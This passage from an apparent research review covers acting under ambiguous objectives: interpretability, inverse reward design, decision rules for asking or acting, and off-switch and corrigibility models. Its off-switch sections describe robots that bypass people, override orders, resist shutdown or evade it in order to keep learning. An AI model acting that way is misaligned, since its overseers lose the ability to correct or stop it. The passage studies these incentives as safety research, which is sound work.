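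| Trained on all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on all four groups. SHIFT edits one model instead of choosing between several, but a developer could use the same inspection to tell a profession classifier from a gender classifier.

The missing information came from the person who judged the 67 features, who had to know that gender was irrelevant. Judging them was easy here, but it would be much harder if the readings were "this is true" and "evaluators would judge this true", because the features behind them might respond to nearly the same text. Marks and colleagues also interpreted the features using a large collection of general text, which probably mentions some male nurses. So although they never used labels for such cases, the experiment doesn't fully show what a developer could do without ever seeing one.

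SHIFT is also limited by its autoencoders, which left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained. It cannot remove an unintended signal that the autoencoders fail to capture. When Marks and colleagues tried to use individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none.

Later studies extended the method but relied on more information about the spurious feature. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge the features and improved biased classifiers built on both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, but it first used knowledge of the spurious signal to select candidate features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improved profession accuracy by a further 1.7% with more specialised autoencoders. It chose which features to remove by measuring their effect on a balanced set, so it needed the distinguishing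 cases that SHIFT was designed not to need.

### Can a model's internals predict which reading it follows?

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied 270 small networks that classified strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training strings. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. Both accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "))((".

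All the networks classified at least 99% of ordinary held-out strings correctly, but they behaved differently on the distinguishing strings. Of the 270 networks, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, a rule nobody had intended. They followed this rule only on the distinguishing strings, since it would have failed on many of the training strings.

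The researchers then looked for signs of the nesting rule using only ordinary strings. They examined attention heads, the parts of a network that control which symbols it draws information from. Some heads distinguished positions where the brackets had broken the nesting rule from positions where they had not. Networks with such heads usually followed the rule on the new strings.

These attention heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced the networks to attend equally to all earlier symbols, some networks followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but others followed it more often. The same change reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average. A developer who uses the training data to test which parts of a model matter could therefore miss parts that matter a great deal on new inputs.

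The researchers also knew both rules in advance and could check their predictions on strings that distinguish the two rules, advantages that a developer would often lack. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

Inspecting one model reveals little about others trained on the same data. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, even a perfectly accurate explanation describes only one arbitrary model from the near-optimal set. A developer choosing by inspection must therefore examine every candidate. The paper proposes making models easier to compare by fixing a list of concepts before training and requiring every model to use them to produce its output.

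*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should test an interpretation by whether it predicts behaviour after they break the competing shortcuts. This test requires cases that distinguish between interpretations. A developer who has none can only test the method on other models, and success there may not carry over to their own. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. How easily interpretability methods could detect the quirk depended heavily on how the training data was produced, even when the quirk was equally strong.

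## How should a system act while several readings remain open?

A system may have to act before anyone can tell it which reading is right. The user may be busy, or the first case where the readings lead to different actions may come up in the middle of a task. The best action then depends on how likely each reading is and how much harm the action would do under each one.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

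*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to estimate these probabilities when a developer has written a reward function. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, and relies on it mainly in the kinds of situation the developer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may take a shortcut through lava.

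The reward for a path is a weighted sum wᵀφ, where φ counts features such as squares of grass crossed, and w contains their weights. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice writes, and φ̃ the average feature counts of a robot that follows them on the training maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. The probability that the true weights are w is then

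P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the robot's beliefs before it sees Alice's reward, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so the fraction measures how well her choice does compared with the alternatives.

No path on the training maps crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, Alice's reward changes the robot's beliefs about grass but not its beliefs about lava.

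Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. They sampled weights from the posterior, the probabilities given by the formula, and had the robot plan for the worst of them. This robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed Alice's reward literally. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain throughout training, but later one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot usually went to the real target, where the two readings still matched.

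The method also worked without a lava detector when Alice's reward was a direct function of 50 raw measurements per square. It did worse when the robot's only information about the terrain came from a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, which could misclassify lava as a target.

### Four rules for acting

Suppose a user whose desk is covered in papers tells an assistant to "clear my desk". The user may want the papers kept or shredded. The payoffs below are invented.

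| Act | User wants the papers kept | User wants the papers shredded |
|---|---|---|
| File the papers | 10 | 4 |
| Shred the papers | −100 | 10 |
| Ask, then do the best act | 9 | 9 |

Shredding the wrong papers does far more harm than filing the wrong ones. Asking first carries a penalty of 1, but it lets the system choose the best action, which has a reward of 10.

One rule is to **maximise the average** over the readings. If q is the probability that the user wants the papers shredded, the average payoffs are:

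- filing: 10(1 − q) + 4q = 10 − 6q
- shredding: −100(1 − q) + 10q = 110q − 100
- asking: 9

If the assistant can't ask, filing is better than shredding until q reaches 110/116, or about 0.95. If it can ask, asking is best when q is between 1/6 and 109/110 (about 0.99), so an assistant that is 98% sure the user wants the papers shredded should still ask first.

A more cautious rule is to **maximise the worst case**. The worst payoff is 4 for filing, −100 for shredding and 9 for asking, so the assistant asks, or files if it can't ask.

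The assistant could also **minimise the greatest regret**, where regret is the difference between an act's payoff and that of the best act under the same reading. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this rule to policies. In the notation used earlier for returns, it chooses the policy π that minimises

max_R [ max_π′ V^R(π′) − V^R(π) ],

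where R ranges over the candidate rewards. On the desk, the greatest regret is 6 for filing, 110 for shredding and 1 for asking, so this rule also favours asking.

The last rule is to **ask first**, whatever the probabilities. This rule never loses more than 1 here, but the assistant would interrupt the user even when the answer was almost certain.

### What is an answer worth?

The value of information is the average payoff of the best act after learning the answer, minus that of the best act available now:

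E_answer[ max_a E(payoff of a | answer) ] − max_a E(payoff of a).

At q = 0.5, the best act without asking is filing, which yields 7 on average. With the answer, the assistant always gets 10. The value of information is therefore 3, and asking gains 2 after subtracting the penalty for asking. The value of information can't be negative, because the assistant could always ignore the answer. It is zero if no answer would change what the assistant does.

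This makes it different from a measure of how much uncertainty a question removes. Asking whether the user prefers blue or green folders might remove as much uncertainty as asking about the shredder, but the answer matters much less.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant on this principle. It uses a language model to list what the user might mean, weigh the possibilities and simulate answers to a question. It asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. On ambiguous factual questions, two methods based on reducing uncertainty came close to its accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with one of the models tested. On simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied about as many of the user's hidden preferences as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh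 of the questions. Language models played the users in these tests, and real people might answer less helpfully.

Mistaken answers can greatly reduce the value of asking. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer about the papers 5% of the time, again with q = 0.5. If the answer is "keep", filing is worth 9.7 on average. If it is "shred", shredding is worth only 4.5, because the user might still want the papers. The average of the two is 7.1, so the value of information falls from 3 to 0.1. That is too little to justify asking, so filing without asking is better.

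*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a robot that has diagnosed a fault and can either attempt a repair or consult a person. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the penalty for asking is 3, the robot should ask when its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If the penalty is 10, it should never ask.

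An agent may also be able to search for the answer itself. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the agent should ask immediately if the fee for a question is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the fee is 8, and after six if it is 60.

A system also has less reason to ask when the user can easily correct its mistakes. Suppose the user can look at the filed papers and reply "no, shred them", which raises the value of filing under the second reading from 4 to 8. Filing is then better than asking until q reaches 1/2, rather than 1/6. The value of shredding stays the same, because nobody can undo it. The assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made this adjustment in one test. It was the only method there that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct its answers.

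However, their assistant looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question may be worth asking because its answer makes a useful second question possible.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

If the same act is best under every reading, the system can take it without choosing between them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies when this holds for rewards learned from data. A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions would fit even unlimited data equally well.

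Let f(R) be the data that reward R would produce, and g(R) the result that the developer wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

They found that most kinds of data meet this condition when the developer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment. One exception is error-free comparisons between outcomes. These might show that a person prefers A to B and B to C, but not whether the person prefers B for certain or an even chance of A or C. Comparisons with errors can reveal more, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. This only works if the mistakes follow a known formula, and real people's mistakes may not.

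Regan and Boutilier's experiments show that a system can find the best policy while much about the rewards remains uncertain. They generated 20 small decision problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, and asked yes-or-no questions about whether a given reward exceeded some value. By concentrating on rewards that affected the maximum regret, they found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The total width of the ranges of possible reward values was still 68% of what it had been at the start. Always asking about the widest range reduced this to 16%, but it took longer to find a good policy.

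Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can cause failure in another. Suppose a door leads to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. One reward function gives 5 for entering either room, while another gives 10 for room 1 and 0 for room 2. Opening the door yields an average reward of 5 under both functions, so a system cannot use demonstrations in this building to tell them apart. In a building where the door always leads to room 2, opening it yields 5 under the first function and 0 under the second.

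Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a data source cannot reveal such changes, the learned reward could give any value to actions whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. The result applies to rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as in the example. A developer who checks that all the readings agree in training therefore has to check again after a distribution shift.

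### Problems with averaging

Averaging over the readings accounts for how bad each outcome is, but it can cancel out disagreement between them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising a plan's average reward across the readings is the same as maximising a single, averaged reward function. If the robot's prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the average weight is zero, as it was in Alice's reward. The robot would then drive through the lava despite its uncertainty, so the researchers had it plan for the worst case.

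Averages also depend on the scale of each reward. Multiplying every payoff under one reading by 20 does not change which acts are best under that reading, so demonstrations of the best behaviour cannot determine the scale. If the payoffs in the "shredded" column are multiplied by 20, they become 80 for filing and 200 for shredding. The averages at q = 0.5 are then 45 for filing and 50 for shredding, so an assistant that can't ask would now shred the papers. Minimising the greatest regret leads to the same choice, because that regret is now 120 for filing and 110 for shredding.

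There may be no correct scale for comparing the readings. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers agents that are unsure which ethical theory is right, and assumes that some theories have no common unit of value. The agents can instead choose by a vote among the theories, but one of the voting methods can select an outcome even when every theory prefers another. The paper also suggests inferring a common scale from experts' judgments about what to do in particular cases.

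When two readings are exact opposites, the average gives a learner nothing to work with. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network with two rewards, one for matching whether the last number in the prompt was odd or even and one for doing the opposite. The average reward was always zero, so ordinary training had no effect. Their alternative samples n answers Y₁, …, Y_n and maximises

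E_R[ max_i R(Y_i) ],

which gives credit if at least one answer is good under each reading. The network learned to produce both kinds of answer. With two readings, each with one correct answer, and two samples, it should give each answer as often as its reading is likely to be right.

This is useful when a user can choose between several drafts. It suits the desk example less well, because the assistant can do only one thing with the papers. With two samples and q = 0.5, an assistant that can't ask would shred the papers about 5% of the time, even though filing them scores far higher on average.

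### Problems with planning for the worst

A single unlikely reading can stop a system that plans for the worst case from doing anything. Suppose the user may instead have meant "take away the coffee cups", in which case filing the papers scores −5 and shredding them scores −100. Leaving the papers alone scores 0 under all three readings. If the assistant can't ask and follows the worst-case rule, it will leave the papers alone, however unlikely the coffee-cup reading is. If it minimises its greatest regret instead, it will still file them, because filing has a greatest regret of 6, compared with 10 for leaving them alone.

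Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. *UBP2* (2026) tested this kind of caution in simulated robot tasks by penalising plans whose rewards were uncertain. Average success fell from 86% to 51% on one task and from 78% to 31% on another, though the results varied widely between runs. The paper suggests that its uncertainty estimates were useful for exploring during training but did not reliably measure risk.

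The worst-case rule also depends on where each reading places zero. If we subtract the payoff of shredding from every number in each column of the original desk table, the differences between acts stay the same, but the worst payoff becomes −6 for filing, −1 for asking and 0 for shredding. The rule would then make the assistant shred the papers without asking. Regret avoids this problem because it sets the best act under each reading to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for their robot. The average behaviour in training worked best, although they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

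One compromise combines the average with the worst outcomes. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) maximises

λ · (average payoff) + (1 − λ) · (average payoff in the worst share α of cases).

Suppose the assistant can't ask, q is 0.97, α is 5% and λ is one half. Shredding has the higher average, 6.7 compared with 4.2 for filing. But in the worst 5% of cases, shredding averages −56 and filing averages 4, so filing has a much higher combined score. Unlike the pure worst-case rule, this rule gives a disaster less weight as it becomes less likely.

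Developers who train language models against several reward models face a similar choice. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are more cautious, but they don't always work best. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems using eight judges, of which six, three or one were correct. Rewarding sets of answers worked better than taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement.

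A developer can also calculate how bad the worst case is before deciding whether to act. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated road where the learner must estimate how strongly a person prefers one driving policy to another. After six pieces of feedback, the answer could be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. Choosing the midpoint, 0.20, limits the error to 0.82, while an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by 1.64. The true value was 0.39. But the range includes zero, so it is still uncertain which policy the person prefers. The calculation is useful here mainly because it shows that the learner needs more feedback.

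*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) objects that the worst-case approach may be too conservative and is often hard to compute. As an alternative, it discusses averaging over all the rewards that fit. Averaging again requires a prior, since even weighting all the rewards equally assumes they are equally likely.

### When the right reading is missing

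All of these rules depend only on the readings in the set. Suppose the assistant is considering two readings, "shred the papers" and "shred the papers and recycle the strips", but the user wants to keep the papers. Shredding looks best on average, in the worst case and by regret. The assistant also calculates that asking whether to shred them has zero value, because the answer would be "yes" under both readings.

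*SafeCommit* (2026) proposes a strict check that lets an agent act only if the action is safe under every hypothesis it has retained. Otherwise, the agent gathers more information, defers or uses a cautious default. The check would prevent shredding in the original example but not in this one.

Inverse reward design has the same limit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that it cannot work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot recorded each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three probably could not express what Alice wants.

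A larger set of readings is less likely to omit the intended one. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025) acts without seeing its user's goal, which could be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰. All of these goals, however, come from a distribution fixed in advance. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that such methods can represent doubt about which utility function describes a person's values but not about whether any single function does.

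An assistant could reserve some probability for a reading it has not thought of. If it gives a 5% chance to an unknown reading under which shredding has a payoff of −100, the average payoff of shredding falls from 10 to 4.5, and asking an open question becomes worthwhile even if it lowers the payoff by 1. The assistant still needs some idea of which acts might be harmful under an unknown reading. Shredding is an obvious candidate because nobody can undo it.

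## Does doubt about the objective keep a system open to correction?

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can gain by asking, because the answer may change what it does. Similar uncertainty might give a system a reason to leave its off switch alone. If it is trying to satisfy someone's preferences and that person tries to switch it off, it has probably misread them. A system with a fixed goal has no such reason, since it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off.

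*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a simple model. A robot considering an act can go ahead without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the act and letting the human allow it or press the off switch. The payoff is the act's value to the human, which the human knows and the robot does not.

The model is an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind such games: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is unsure at first what they are, and it ultimately learns about them from human behaviour.

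### Why deferring pays, and when it stops paying

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off yields 0. An informed human would allow the act only if it was good, so deferring yields an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now let p be the probability that the act is good. Deferring yields 10p more than switching off, because good acts still go ahead. It yields 20(1 − p) more than acting at once, because the human stops the bad ones. Its advantage over the better of these two alternatives is therefore

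Δ = min{10p, 20(1 − p)}.

The advantage of deferring is positive whenever both outcomes are possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the same for any beliefs about the act's value, provided the human always decides correctly. But the advantage shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so a robot with no doubt gains nothing by deferring.

Human error can then tip the balance. Suppose the human errs with probability e, blocking good acts and allowing bad ones equally often. In the original example, deferring now yields

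0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 20e = 6 − 14e,

which beats switching off only while e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. Above that, the robot switches itself off, which at least does no harm. The more worrying case is a robot that expects the act to be good, because its alternative to deferring is to bypass the human.

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to an informed human | Advantage of deferring | Error rate above which deferring is not best |
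|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A system is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

They also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake. This human allows an act of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a higher β means more erratic choices. If β is 10, the human blocks the +10 act 27% of the time but allows the −20 act only 12% of the time, and deferring in the original example still yields about 3.4. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

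Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · P(correction),

where π is the probability that the human allows the act, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term multiplies the robot's doubt by how strongly the human's decision responds to the act's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were random, as they would be if lightning struck the switch.

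Developers can't fix this just by making the robot more doubtful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its doubt matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

An assistant that is unsure of the objective may still act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. If the assistant had more than about a 1.2% chance of mishearing Alice's answer, booking without asking would be better.

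Neth also points out that information is guaranteed not to have negative value only for agents that maximise average payoff and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead them. Developers who choose a cautious decision rule for other reasons could therefore weaken a system's incentive to defer.

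### Should a robot obey an imperfect human?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers what a human wants from a series of orders. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it overrides orders that seem mistaken. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best.

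"Should Robots be Obedient?" argues that a robot can serve people better by choosing when to obey than by always obeying. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. But this depends on the robot having a good model of what people care about. When the model left out relevant features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than blind obedience.

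Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, and they propose a way to detect features missing from a robot's model. If the model is right, the preferences the robot infers from a single order should nearly always favour that same order. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, records how often this happens, and keeps obeying afterwards if it happens too rarely.

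### Wrong priors and programming errors

The results so far mostly assume that the robot's beliefs are reasonable. Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong inside the system.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. There is a 10% chance that the robot's program contains a sign error, which makes it compute the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky act whatever the human advises, because it computes the act's value as at least 2. It loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot could gain in the remaining cases.

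Adding a shutdown command that the robot can choose to ignore doesn't help. The faulty robot is still unsure whether the risky act is worth 2 or 54, but it would continue either way. Doubt keeps a system open to correction only if it includes the possibility that the system should stop, so the failure here again comes from the missing intended reading.

A less extreme error can have the same effect. Suppose a robot is wrongly 99% sure that the act in the earlier example is good and believes that the human errs 5% of the time. If the human says no, the robot will still think the act is 84% likely to be good, with an expected value of about 5.2, so it will treat the objection as a probable mistake.

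Carey compares this with a robot whose program forces it to obey shutdown commands. The human orders the safe act, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one instead. This yields 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid reaching the point where the human can shut it down, it will do so.

The trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues doesn't solve the problem either. Carey imagines a program that records a good act and a bad one as the same act. The robot would appear to predict every order correctly, pass the test, and then keep choosing the bad act. Carey prefers a small, separate shutdown module with code simple enough to verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. The module should work even if the prior and the reward function are wrong.

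### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

A correct model is still not enough if the human and the AI have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that has obtained code to delete a person's files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it yields 0.

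| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always defers, the person has to decide whether to run the code without knowing its type. Running it has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0. The overall average payoff is then 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and deferring only when the code is modern. This raises the average to 1.75, the highest possible without further communication. An AI that shares the person's goal exactly will therefore bypass a perfectly rational person half the time.

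Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if its information adds nothing to the human's. If the human's information adds nothing to the AI's, the AI never needs to defer. Full communication would also remove the problem here, because if the AI could tell the person the type of code, the person could make the right decision every time and the average payoff would rise to 2.

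Giving the person some of the missing information can make the AI defer less, though. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and the AI does best by always deferring. Showing the person the full number raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but to achieve it the AI runs one type of code without asking.

Bypassing the person does no harm in these examples, because the payoff function captures exactly what the person wants. Garber and colleagues warn that a real payoff function may capture only part of what people want.

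### The problem of fully updated deference

In the basic game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. If the human in the original example errs 10% of the time, deferring yields 4.6, while a robot that could reliably learn the act's value another way would get 6.

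A robot also has more reason to stay on when the game has more than one round. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe a robot that has 100 rounds and two possible acts, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the first act, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns from this that the first act is bad, but it does better by staying on and proposing the other act in the next round. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem, because a rational human would then order a shutdown only if neither act was worthwhile.

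Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers the incentive to stay on and learn a fundamental problem for assistance games. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, but it can't tell which of the other two they want, so letting people take over could be better than guessing.

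But an even better option for the AI is to resist shutdown, find out which one people want, and make that. If people want neither, the AI will never discover this, because its prior excludes that possibility. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

Uncertainty that an AI can't resolve doesn't keep it open to correction. Yudkowsky argues that the AI will stop investigating when more evidence is no longer worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. It will then maximise the average over the remaining readings, as if it had a single fixed goal. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

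### Replies from work on assistance games

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, answered Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell argued that the AI could become certain of a badly wrong goal only if its prior had ruled out the right one. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. Russell also treated "keep observing" as one more action the AI could propose. Unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless, the AI would have the usual reason to let people veto it.

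This second reply works within the model, but it requires people who can judge whether the AI should continue. If they make mistakes and the AI expects to learn more reliably by itself, it again has an incentive to bypass them.

Russell added that a slightly wrong goal might be acceptable. If pursuing it gave people 99.9% of the benefit of the right goal, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI. But this assumes that a small error in the goal causes only a small loss, and reward hacking gives reason to doubt that.

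Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on a goal far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that never needed correction, but not one that would let people fix a mistake in the rule. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an AI could form a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the critics also rely on strong assumptions. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk but drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an AI that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once someone asks, because the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. To predict a catastrophe, critics must assume that the AI is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically.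 Thorstad says they have yet to defend this assumption. Carey's faulty robot shows that such an AI is possible, but not how likely it is.

Gleave accepts that a wrong model is a serious problem but questions whether people want complete deference. An assistant that asked for approval before every minor action would be almost useless. Gleave would prefer one that asks only when it is unsure, as long as its confidence is well calibrated.

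An agent can also defer for reasons other than doubt. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent separate objectives for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth and limiting side effects, all of which take priority over its task. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of the game with private information. Learning more about the task would not remove the agent's reason to defer, but developers would still have to implement these objectives correctly.

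## What do AI assistants do with requests that have several readings?

The agents in assistance games start with an explicit range of things people might want, but a language-model assistant starts with only a request. It may act on one reading without identifying any others.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 animated film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 remake. An assistant can respond in four ways:

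| Response | Example | What happens to the other readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Which film do you mean?" | They stay open until the user replies |
| Offer several answers | "Holloway in 1967, Johansson in 2016" | They stay open, and the user chooses |
| State an assumption and proceed | "Assuming you mean the 1967 film, Holloway" | The assistant drops them, but the user can see this and object |
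| Answer as if nothing were missing | "Sterling Holloway" | The assistant drops them without telling the user |

The last response resembles ordinary training, which also settles on one reading and keeps no record of the others.

The best response depends on the task. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a method for questions about images, prompts models to ask a clarifying question on one dataset and to list every possible referent on another. Listing works when the answers are short but is less practical for a long report. An agent that has to act may be able to follow only one reading, since it can't, for example, both file and shred the same papers.

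A stated assumption also has to be precise. According to *What Is a Clarification?*, a clarified question must have only one answer and keep the original meaning. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" has one answer but changes the meaning. "Assuming you mean the film" would still allow more than one answer, because it leaves two films to choose from.

### Deep research agents rarely ask

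Deep research agents search the web over many steps and then write long reports with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how three of these agents handle incomplete questions.

To learn what people leave out, the study collected questions that three junior researchers had asked one of the agents and then revised because the answer was unsatisfactory. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version added information missing from the first. The first version lacked limits on scope in 45% of these cases, exact technical terms in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%.

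The team then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored each answer against the complete question. One question was about using a particular drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the operation, the agent wrote more about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The table shows what happened when the team removed all three kinds of detail. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

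| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing | Relative fall in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% | 35.5–62.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% | 25.8–64.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% | 40.0–60.2% |

The agents asked even less often when a question lacked only its scope. None did so in more than 1.7% of runs on any benchmark.

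Users may find this hard to detect. For the two agents that cite their sources, the citations supported the claims about as often as before, so an agent can write a well-sourced report that answers a different question from the one the user had in mind. Fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question and more had no visible source, so the agents were probably filling in the missing details from what they had learned in training.

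In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents miss may be mild enough to fill with a plausible guess, while the ones they notice may leave more doubt about what the user wants. If so, asking may be better than proceeding on an assumption. No user was there to correct the stated assumptions, so the scores leave out the main advantage of stating them.

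Some of the lost quality was unavoidable, because no agent could reliably guess a detail removed from the question. The agents may also have asked so rarely partly because of how developers build them. For instance, the public version of DR Tulu did not support follow-up messages. The team did not test closed commercial research agents, which may ask more often.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

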